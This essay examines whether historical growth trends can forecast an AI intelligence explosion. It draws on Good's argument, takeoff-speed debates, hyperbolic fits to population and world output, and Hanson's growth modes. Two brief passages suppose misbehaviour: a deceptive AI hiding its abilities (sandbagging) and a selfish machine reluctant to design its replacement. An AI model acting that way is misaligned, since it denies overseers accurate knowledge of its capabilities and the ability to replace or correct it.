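# Can past trends forecast an intelligence explosion?

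## What an intelligence explosion is, and what a trend forecast assumes

An intelligence explosion is a speed-up of AI progress, caused by AI itself, that is fast enough to compress years of advances into months or less. It works through a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, which produces better AI systems that do more of the research. Nobody has observed a complete case. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, but judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion.

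People usually predict how fast something will grow by looking at earlier cases, but no earlier case quite matches an intelligence explosion. Technologies have fed back into their own development before. As Chan and colleagues note, better chips run better chip-design software. But Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that human brains of essentially constant design carried out all the technological progress on record. Writing and computers gave researchers better tools, but no researcher has used the results of research to get a larger or faster brain for further research. Forecasters have therefore turned to long records of other things, such as world output, population, brain size and past inventions, and to models of how research speeds itself up.

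### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 the paper that appeared as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
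4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good believed that someone would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century, and wrote that an explosion would then "unquestionably" follow.

Given the definition, the argument is hard to dispute through step 3. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tightens it a little by arguing that if humans designed the machine, and the machine designs better than humans do, then it can design something better than itself. The problem is in step 4, because "better" can mean better by any amount. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its first redesign adds 10 points. If every later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never reach 120. If every redesign adds 10 percent, they pass 1,000 after 25 generations.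 Each machine designs a better one in both cases, but only the second case leads to anything like an explosion.

Good assumed that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. In reply to B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine merely as clever as a person, he estimated that an ultraintelligent machine would cost roughly twice as much. Good (1962) had already supposed that a machine at a baby's level could become a "baby Newton" for a small extra sum. He gave no argument for either estimate. He did foresee that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and said people should let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

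Chalmers later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis. As Yudkowsky quotes it, a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Chalmers thought denying this was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument.

A thought experiment from *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows both sides. A mind spends a year finding its first improvement to itself. The next may take longer, because the easiest improvement has already been made, or less time, because the mind is now smarter. Human researchers keep making discoveries without getting any smarter, which suggests that there is a great deal to find at a fixed level of intelligence. But fields from agriculture to computer hardware have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same pace of progress.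 In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They argue that it may not if ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck interrupts the loop. Chan and colleagues list the likely bottlenecks as computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs that last months.

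### Growth, takeoff and discontinuity

A faster economy, a fast takeoff and a discontinuity can each happen without the others, though people discussing an intelligence explosion often conflate them. Evidence for one may be only weak evidence for another.

For economic growth, Yudkowsky's example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains. Owners of capital can then turn hardware into skilled labour at will, and the world economy doubles within months. But no mind in the model is smarter than an existing human, so Good would not have recognised this as an intelligence explosion.

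Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The research group AI Impacts cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories describe only duration, so a takeoff can be very fast and still continuous, meaning that AI passes through every intermediate level of ability.

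A discontinuity is a sudden jump in progress that would have taken many years on the earlier trend. If the best score on some test has been rising by 10 points a year and a new system beats the record by 100, it has jumped ten years ahead. Yudkowsky expects something like this from AI and compares it to the first nuclear bomb, which had no slightly worse predecessor. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects gradual change, though he puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at about one in three. He replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

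Part of this dispute is about what to measure. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The AI's ability grows at a constant rate throughout, but the effects people care about arrive almost all at once.

In February 2018, Christiano proposed a test that replaces these adjectives with a measurement. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise any takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles also lies inside some four-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling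 should likewise come before a two-year one.

"Slow" is a misleading word for this. World output now grows roughly 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years, while doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a later essay on the same blog, adds that a slow takeoff is in one sense faster, since gradual progress stays ahead of sudden progress until the jump. The essay also describes Tom Davidson's alternative of estimating the time between AI that could automate 20 percent of jobs and AI that could automate all of them.

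Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked at a period when world output came close to failing a test of this form. Output doubled in the three centuries after 1300, although it had not doubled over the 1,200 years before. But it had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year span, ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

A takeoff could fail Christiano's test without any discontinuity in AI. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI perfectly substitutes for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output, so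 the total nearly doubled. Ordinary growth in human output completes that doubling, and the takeoff passes the test. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year and human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. The total has risen by only about 12 percent over the previous four years, so the takeoff fails the test even though AI output followed a single exponential curve.

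The test can also err in the opposite direction, because world output may stay on trend while AI does not. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that world output is an overrated measure of takeoff in general. Yudkowsky gives more specific reasons, which are that regulators may keep capable systems off the market for years and that a deceptive AI might hide its abilities. The test is best read as a measure of the economy, which has an uncertain link to what AI systems can do.

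### Three growth curves

Elasticity helps in comparing forms of growth. It is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. If 1 percent more researchers produce 0.5 percent more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the level. If *y* is the level, the yearly increase is a constant in the linear case, a constant times *y* in the exponential case and, in the simplest hyperbolic case, a constant times *y*². The exponent on *y* (0, 1 or 2) is the elasticity of the yearly increase with respect to the level. The table starts all three at 100, with an initial growth rate of 2 a year.

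| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 111 |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 20 | 140 | 149 | 167 |
| 30 | 160 | 181 | 250 |
| 40 | 180 | 221 | 500 |
| 49 | 198 | 264 | 5,000 |

After ten years, the highest of the three curves is only about 4 percent above the lowest. A forecaster whose data were accurate to within 5 percent could fit any of them to that decade and would have no statistical reason to prefer one, even though their forecasts for year 49 differ by a factor of 25.

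The hyperbolic column follows the formula *y* = 5,000 / (50 − *t*), where *t* is the year, so it has no finite value at year 50. The first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. Chalmers describes the same arithmetic in what he calls a speed explosion. In his example, computer designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and the designers themselves run on computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physical limits would intervene, as Chalmers says, so the equation must stop being true by the time it reaches infinity. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, but an observer could only check the looser definition,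 in which years of advances happen in months.

A hyperbola passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. In the table's formula, the level doubles over the four years from 42 to 46, before it first doubles within a single year, between years 48 and 49. This fits Christiano's view that AI is a further step in hyperbolic growth already under way. Good's feedback loop need not produce a hyperbola. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop produces acceleration without outside help only if the relevant elasticity is above one.

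### What an extrapolation assumes

Extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing the curve that fitted its past values. Every extrapolation assumes that the causes of the past curve will persist or keep changing as they have before. For example, a trend can be steady because growth in the number of researchers has offset the growing difficulty of the research. Extending that trend also assumes that the number of researchers will keep growing at the same rate.

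Two measures of AI ability recur in this debate. The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives a simple example of extrapolation. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend continues, the best score will be about 4.4 in October 2028. The paper calls this forecast naive and notes that AI's own contribution to AI research could speed up progress. A straight line fitted to data from before that contribution mattered cannot account for such a speedup.

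A forecast can depend heavily on the choice of curve, as the time horizon shows. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), and METR fitted an exponential curve to it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's data, one for base models and one for the reasoning abilities that developers added from 2024. METR's curve keeps getting steeper, while the S-shaped alternative levels off in the near future.

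Evidence from later in 2026 points away from a plateau, at least on another measure. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts in research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running. One of its measures, a "compute multiplier", had been doubling every 14 months, but from December 2025 it doubled every 3 months (95 percent confidence interval: 1.7 to 5 months).

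A trend break is a lasting change in the rate or form of growth that the earlier curve did not contain. A discontinuity, by contrast, is a jump in level that may leave the growth rate unchanged. To find the break, *TasteVal* tried every model release date that left at least three models on each side. It fitted separate exponential trends before and after each date, then chose the date at which two trends improved most on one. Because this search picks the most favourable date, *TasteVal* let the date vary when calculating the interval, which made the interval wider than a fixed date would have.

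The choice of baseline matters as much as the statistics. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which deals with how AI companies might detect an acceleration, recommends fitting the baseline to a fixed period. If analysts keep refitting it to recent data, a steady acceleration makes the baseline steeper too, so they may never detect a break from the trend, however large the total change.

Besides extending a curve, a forecaster can take the outside view, which bases a forecast on how similar past cases turned out and ignores the details of the present one. The cases that the forecaster treats as similar are called the reference class. An inside view starts from the details and causes of the present case. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he came to the distinction. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school curriculum, and after a year's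 work its members guessed that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had made the same guess, how similar teams had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's own team took eight years.

He calls the accuracy of that figure a fluke, and says that an outside view gives the right general range only if the forecaster chose the reference class properly. The choice was fairly obvious for a textbook, but for AI people have proposed the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the step from chimpanzees to humans, chess programs and the atomic bomb. These cases imply different answers even about whether the change should be gradual or sudden. Yudkowsky takes such disagreement as a sign that the new case differs too much from the past ones to extrapolate from them.

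## World population and output fitted with one accelerating curve

A forecaster can avoid choosing among past cases by treating the whole of human history as one case. Over the past 12,000 years, world population and gross world product (the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year) have grown, and their percentage growth rates have risen. Several researchers have fitted a single hyperbolic curve to this record. If such curves continue, they reach infinity in the twenty-first century, and some people take that as a sign that another great acceleration is coming.

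### The hyperbolic law

If *y* is the level of population or output, the law behind these curves is

growth rate = *s* · *y^B*

The constant *s* sets the overall speed. The exponent *B* is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to the level. With *B* = 0.55, an economy that is 1 percent larger grows about 0.55 percent faster, for example at 3.0165 percent a year instead of 3. If *B* is zero, the growth rate does not depend on size, so growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy grows. The hyperbolic column in the earlier table used *B* = 1.

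Multiplying the growth rate by *y* gives the yearly increase, *dy/dt* = *s* · *y^(1+B)*. Dividing both sides by *y^(1+B)* and integrating from a starting level *y₀* gives

*y^(−B)* = *y₀^(−B)* − *sBt*

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year. When it reaches zero, *y* is infinite, which happens at *t* = *y₀^(−B)* / (*sB*). Since *s* · *y₀^B* is just the growth rate at the start, this simplifies to

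years until infinity = 1 / (*B* × current growth rate)

On this curve, an economy growing at 3 percent a year with *B* = 0.55 therefore reaches infinite output in 1 / (0.55 × 0.03) years, or about 61 years. Output doubles in the first 19 years, again in the next 13 and again in the next 9, and each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the one before.

### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois argued that people differ from fruit flies in a milk bottle, which breed more slowly as they crowd one another. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the limits of its environment. They fitted the hyperbolic law to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years and got

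population = 179 billion / *T*^0.99

where *T* is the number of years left until late 2026. This corresponds to a *B* of about 1. The best estimate of the date was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and they announced it as Friday 13 November 2026.

The forecast applied only if population kept growing as it had before. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe that population would become infinite, and used the equation to get attention. He and his co-authors wanted the world to halve its birth rate. But they took the fit seriously, and calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Those errors are roughly a quarter of the time then remaining for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and an eighth for Napoleon, so the curve had held up fairly well for a thousand years.

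World population stopped following the curve long before that date. The table compares the 1960 curve with the population series in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which was assembled from earlier estimates. The last figure is a United Nations estimate from IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.

| Year | 1960 curve at start of year (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
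|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

World population stayed above the curve for three decades. Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell below the curve only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

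Population growth had peaked much earlier, at 2.1 percent in 1968 according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), or at about 2.3 percent in 1963 according to IBTimes UK. The curve required growth of 1.5 percent in 1960 and 1.9 percent by the mid-1970s, and from about then actual growth was too slow. But population was already so far above the curve that it took almost twenty more years to drop below it. Anyone checking the forecast in 1990 against total population alone would have seen nothing wrong.

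Population growth slowed because women had fewer children, an average of 4.97 in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. IBTimes UK lists the usual causes, including contraception, women's education and employment, and the growth of cities. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. If Galor is right, technology supported population growth for most of history and then began to slow it. No curve fitted to the earlier data could have revealed this reversal. It is an example of the Lucas critique, the argument that an observed relationship may fail once the conditions behind it change.

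### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his co-authors had only a loose explanation of why larger populations should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact one in 1993, in a paper that took the population record back to one million BC. More people have more ideas, and because using an idea doesn't use it up, a single idea can raise output everywhere. In a world close to subsistence, as Thomas Malthus argued, higher output leads to a larger population rather than richer people. The larger population then has even more ideas.

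A simple version shows how this produces the hyperbolic law. Let output be *A* · *P^(2/3)*, where *A* is technology and *P* is population. The exponent is below one because more people have to share the same land. If output per person stays at subsistence, *A* must rise in proportion to *P^(1/3)*, so a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. Now let the yearly improvement in *A* be proportional to *P* · *A^c*, where *c* measures how much existing technology helps people find more. The growth rate of population is then proportional to *P^B*, with

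*B* = 1 − (1 − *c*) / 3

If every person improves technology by a fixed percentage, *c* is 1 and *B* is 1, as in the 1960 fit. If every person adds a fixed amount, *c* is 0 and *B* is 2/3. Growth still accelerates in the second case, even though each person's ideas improve technology by a shrinking percentage. Growth becomes exponential only when *c* falls to −2.

Some modern estimates fall outside that margin. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied how much research the United States needed for its productivity growth, and Roodman translates their result into a *c* of about −2.1, which would make *B* slightly negative. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, similarly found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from recent data. But Bloom's data cover 1930 to 2015 and may not be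 a good guide to how farmers improved their methods in 3000 BC.

Kremer's own estimate of *B*, from data ending in 1960, was 1.22 with a standard error of 0.11. Fertility fell worldwide soon after, and higher output no longer increased population as the model requires.

### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted the law to output instead, because he considers output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. He wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. In 1990 dollars, the series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. No estimates of income per person exist for most dates before 1500, so Roodman interpolated them from population. The ancient output figures therefore mostly reflect population.

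The model adds a constant rate of depreciation and continuous random shocks to the hyperbolic law. Depreciation represents the knowledge and equipment that people lose every year. The shocks have lasting effects because growth depends on the level of output. A plague that lowers output also slows later growth, so it can delay an explosion. Roodman ran the fitted model many times, starting from 10,000 BCE. Output exploded by 3000 BCE in one run, but in others it still had not exploded by 5000 CE.

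His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. The probability that a path never does so is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

Other choices of data change the date somewhat. Using every year after 1950, instead of one observation per decade, lowers *B* to 0.43 and moves the median to 2073. Starting in one million BCE gives 2041 or 2060, depending on how often the data are sampled after 1950. Raising or lowering all the ancient figures within their assumed margins of error gives 2043 or 2050. When Roodman ended the series in 2000 instead of 2019, the median was 2031, sixteen years earlier than with the full series.

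#### Why the date is so early

World output grew about 3 percent in 2019. At that rate, with *B* = 0.55, the formula above gives 61 years, or an explosion in about 2080. Roodman's median is more than thirty years earlier because the model calculates the growth rate from the level of output alone, instead of using the current rate. At the 2019 level, the fitted *s* and *B* imply growth of about 7 percent a year. The formula then gives 25 years, or 2044, and the random shocks account for the small remaining delay before Roodman's median.

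The next table shows how this gap opened. The middle column comes from Roodman's output series, and the last column is the growth rate his fitted law gives for output at the start of each period. All rates are continuously compounded.

| Period | Actual growth (% a year) | Growth under the fitted law (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 1960–70 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 1970–80 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
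| 1980–90 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 2000–10 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 2010–19 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

World output grew much faster than the fitted curve predicts in the 1950s and 1960s, and has grown more slowly than it predicts since the 1980s. Slower population growth accounts for a little over half of the decline in growth between the 1960s and the 2010s, and slower growth in income per person accounts for the rest. Growth would have declined more without China and other poor countries, which have been catching up with rich ones and cannot do so forever.

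The 2047 date depends on growth jumping at once from 3 percent to 7 percent and then accelerating. In the model, the past forty years are a run of bad shocks that have no bearing on the next one. That assumption seems strange when forty years of data all point the same way, and I would give more weight to 2080 than to 2047 if those were the only choices.

#### What the tiny probability means

The 10⁻⁶⁹ probability of no explosion follows from the form of the equation. Apart from random fluctuations, output in the model eventually explodes if it is above a certain threshold, and depreciation shrinks it towards zero if it is below. It cannot level off or keep growing at a steady rate. The estimated threshold is about $69 million a year, roughly a millionth of output in 2019. The probability of no explosion is therefore the probability that ordinary shocks shrink the world economy about a millionfold.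 It does not include the possibility that the equation is wrong.

There is good evidence that the equation is at least incomplete. If it were right, successive observations of output would fall randomly above or below the model's median. Instead, those on the same side tend to cluster, and a statistical test rejects independence (*p* = 0.007). Roodman also refitted the model repeatedly, each time using only data from before the year he was predicting. Output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. Every observation since 1990 has been well below the median. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implies.

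A different problem with the fit to the longer series is that, starting from output in one million BCE, it gives a 98 percent chance that humanity's output never takes off. Roodman suggests that the same parameters may not apply before and after the evolution of language.

Roodman takes the model's infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that matters more as growth speeds up, rather than as a forecast. The missing factor may be the time inventions take to spread, changes in how much people invest as circumstances change, or limits on energy and natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that production uses up, simulated output still took off, but then crashed to almost nothing. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and that this instability could lead to a collapse as well as a boom.

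### One curve or a few separate accelerations?

In 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for hyperbolic growth. He thinks the evidence is very weak for the period before the Industrial Revolution. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

The early acceleration in Roodman's population series depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for the year 1. In the series, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500, so annual growth accelerates from 0.037 percent in the first period to 0.064 percent in the second. If the true population in the year 1 was 50 percent higher, at 252 million, the rates become 0.041 and 0.037 percent, and growth no longer accelerates. Roodman's indicator of uncertainty for that year is plus or minus 75 percent. His robustness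 checks would not detect this kind of error, since they move all the ancient figures in the same direction.

Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's post, provisionally accepted that the data from year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show an acceleration. But he did not think this favoured the alternative, because the noise also removes evidence against a smooth curve.

Garfinkel's alternative is that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition. Growth was slow before it and fast after it, because some barrier disappeared or some new feedback began. He offers several reasons for preferring this view:

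- The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China had around thirty times as many people and similar technology. If population were the main cause of new ideas, this would be surprising.
- Countries of similar size can grow at very different rates. South Korea's growth may have been ten times North Korea's for much of their history, apparently because of institutions.
- Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, and could not expand production without more fertile land. Fossil fuels removed much of that limit.

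Christiano objected that having this many causes makes a sudden change less likely. If institutions, energy, education and trade all affect growth and change at different times, their combined effect should be gradual. Garfinkel replied that historians often see these causes as connected. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade raised English wages, which made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines, and cheap coal made the machines economical to run. Christiano also pointed out that a model with several separate growth periods has more parameters, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong.

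Roodman replied in part that Garfinkel often defined hyperbolic growth as *B* = 1, although growth accelerates to infinity for any *B* above zero. When Garfinkel fitted the law to population before 1700, he got a range for *B* of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes 1 and includes exponential growth (*B* = 0), but it also includes 0.3, at which an economy growing at 3 percent would reach infinite size in 111 years. Garfinkel accepted the point and said that poor data had kept him from giving the regression much weight in either direction.

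Roodman also complained that neither side can say which story fits better without a precise model of the random errors, since any curve fits if the errors can be anything. Kremer had checked his errors, and Roodman's paper goes further, but nobody in the exchange had an equally explicit model of separate accelerations. Roodman's statistical test rejects an exponential model with the same growth process for the whole 12,000 years, which is not what Garfinkel was defending.

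Roodman and Garfinkel are closer on the main question than this suggests. Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and put significant weight on all of them being in the past. Garfinkel wrote that if growth has jumped twice, a simple outside view should give a better than even chance of at least one more jump. Robin Hanson, whose growth modes are the best-known version of the episodic view, forecast a new mode much faster than the present one. Rejecting the single curve therefore removes the reason for expecting an explosion around 2047, since that date comes from extending the curve, but it doesn't imply that growth will stay as it is.

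### Additive growth in productivity

Even constant percentage growth may be too high a forecast for productivity. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, grows exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares this assumption with an additive model, in which productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year.

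Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over short periods but differ greatly over long ones. With growth of 2 percent and measurement noise of 1 percent, the two forecasts take about ten years to differ by two standard deviations. Since 1947, US productivity has risen each year by about 2.5 percent of its 1947 level. That was 2.5 percent growth at first, but only about 1.25 percent once productivity had doubled after forty years, and about 1 percent after sixty. On this view, the well-known productivity slowdown is what linear growth should produce.

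Jones and colleagues tested the models by how well they predicted productivity ten years ahead, using US data from 1890 to 2022. The data up to 1960 did not favour either model. By 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to one, even for someone who initially strongly favoured the exponential one. Jones and colleagues calculated this probability by assuming that one of the two models is correct, and they acknowledge that a model with a weaker upward curve might remain plausible. The additive model also did better in most of 23 countries, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30 to 60 percent larger.

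In the hyperbolic law, additive growth means *B* = −1, since the growth rate halves whenever the level doubles. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is not directly comparable, because world output also includes growth in population and capital, and his series covers 12,000 years, most of them before modern productivity statistics exist.

The two results can both be true. US productivity rose each year by about 0.02 times its 1890 level until the 1930s, and by about 0.07 times that level by 1950. Neither model could have forecast that change. If productivity grows by a constant amount each year for long periods, and that amount sometimes jumps, percentage growth falls within each period but can still rise over centuries. This is closer to Garfinkel's view than to a single curve. The additive model is therefore a good guide to the next decade only if no such jump occurs, and an intelligence explosion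 would be a very large jump.

### Steady growth is also an assumption

Growth theory does not support treating steady growth as the safe forecast and requiring special justification for accelerating growth. Roodman gives an example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In every generation, people invest enough to increase each stock by the amount of output. After one generation, each stock is 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. In the next generation, each stock rises to 6 and output to 36, and in the one after that, they reach 42 and 1,764. Output grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49.

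If technology stayed at 1, output would double every generation. The acceleration comes from investing output in technology as well as in everything else. Growth doesn't accelerate this way in Robert Solow's standard model, because technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy can change. Steady growth is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a result.

The steady growth of the richest countries is also hard to explain. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820. The economist Charles Jones proposed population growth as the most plausible ultimate source of this steadiness, but US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. Without a good explanation for the steady growth so far, there is no strong reason to think it must continue for another century.

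The fitted curves don't identify AI as the cause of the next change. Roodman calls AI the most plausible channel for another explosion, but that is his judgement about technology, since his data contain only dates and amounts of output. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot got a date only two decades earlier than his from population figures that ended in the 1950s, when AI had barely begun as a field. AI could matter if higher output could pay for more artificial researchers, which might restore the link that broke when birth rates fell. Population and output figures can't settle whether this would happen, because it depends on how AI research works.

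## World output read as a series of growth modes

If growth has accelerated in a few separate jumps, a forecaster can use the time between them and the increase in growth rate after each one to estimate when the next jump will come and how large it will be. Robin Hanson has done this since 1998. He divides history into growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth, and concludes that a new mode may begin this century, with the world economy doubling every few weeks.

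### Fitting the modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) started from estimates of world output that the economist Brad De Long derived from population figures. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates, of about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 points and measures output by the number of people it could support at subsistence level. In a May 2000 revision, Hanson fitted the series in two ways.

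The simpler way is to add up several exponential curves. The slowest curve starts out largest, and each faster one starts out negligible but eventually overtakes the slower ones. A sum of four curves missed the data by 1.8 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The four doubling times were 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three of them correspond roughly to hunting, farming and industry, but Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the 58-year curve, which seemed only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough.

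He therefore tried a formula that has a separate setting for how gradual each change is. If *x* is the old mode and *y* the new one,

output = (*x^a* + *y^a*)^(1/*a*)

With *a* = 1, this is the simple sum. With a very large *a*, output equals whichever term is larger, so growth switches to the new rate at once. With *a* close to zero, the switch takes a very long time. Three exponentials combined this way fit slightly better than the sum of four (an average error of 1.7 percent), with the same number of free parameters. In this fit, the change to farming was sharp (*a* = 2.4), perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. The change to industry was very gradual (*a* = 0.094), perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

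Hanson prefers this second fit, which gives the modes in the table. A mode starts when its term becomes the larger one. The first row is an addition from biology.

| Mode | Start | Doubling time | Total growth | Speed relative to previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 65,000-fold (brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 480-fold | 150 times |
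| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 190-fold | 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | over 580-fold by 2000 | 140 times |

The last row looks odd, since industry is much older than 2020 and the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Both numbers result from the gradual transition between growth modes. In this fit, the world economy in 2000 was still less than halfway from farming growth to industrial growth, and its doubling time of about 15 years would keep falling.

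The close fit is less impressive for the hunting mode, which rests on about three numbers. Going from 10,000 people to 4 million takes 8.6 doublings. Over 1.99 million years, that averages one doubling every 230,000 years, however the population changed in between. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* mentions that Hanson himself has complained about the population estimates for this period.

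The curves are also hard to take literally. As Roodman points out, the sum implies that the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, at levels too low to measure. The curve that doubles every 15 years became the largest term in 1903, so a thousand years earlier it would have been smaller by a factor of about 10²⁰. Industry in the year 903 would then have produced far less than one person needs to live. The curves are better at describing when growth sped up than at tracing the history of separate sectors.

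### Do animal brains belong in the series?

Three modes of output give only two transitions, so the first row of the table adds a third. Since about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years. Brain volume divided by body volume to the power 2/3, a common measure of relative brain size, has doubled roughly every 50 million years. Multiplying relative brain size by body volume to the power 2/3 gives brain size, so the two growth rates add up:

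1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34

This gives a doubling time of 34 million years for the largest brains, if the largest animals shared in the rise in relative brain size. On that estimate, growth in the hunting mode was about 150 times faster than brain growth, which is close to the speedups at the later steps.

Hanson included brains because, he argued, an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. That makes brain growth a precondition for output, but not an earlier stage of the same quantity. World output is a total over all people, while the largest brain size comes from a single species, currently the sperm whale. Hanson conceded that brain size does not translate very directly into world product.

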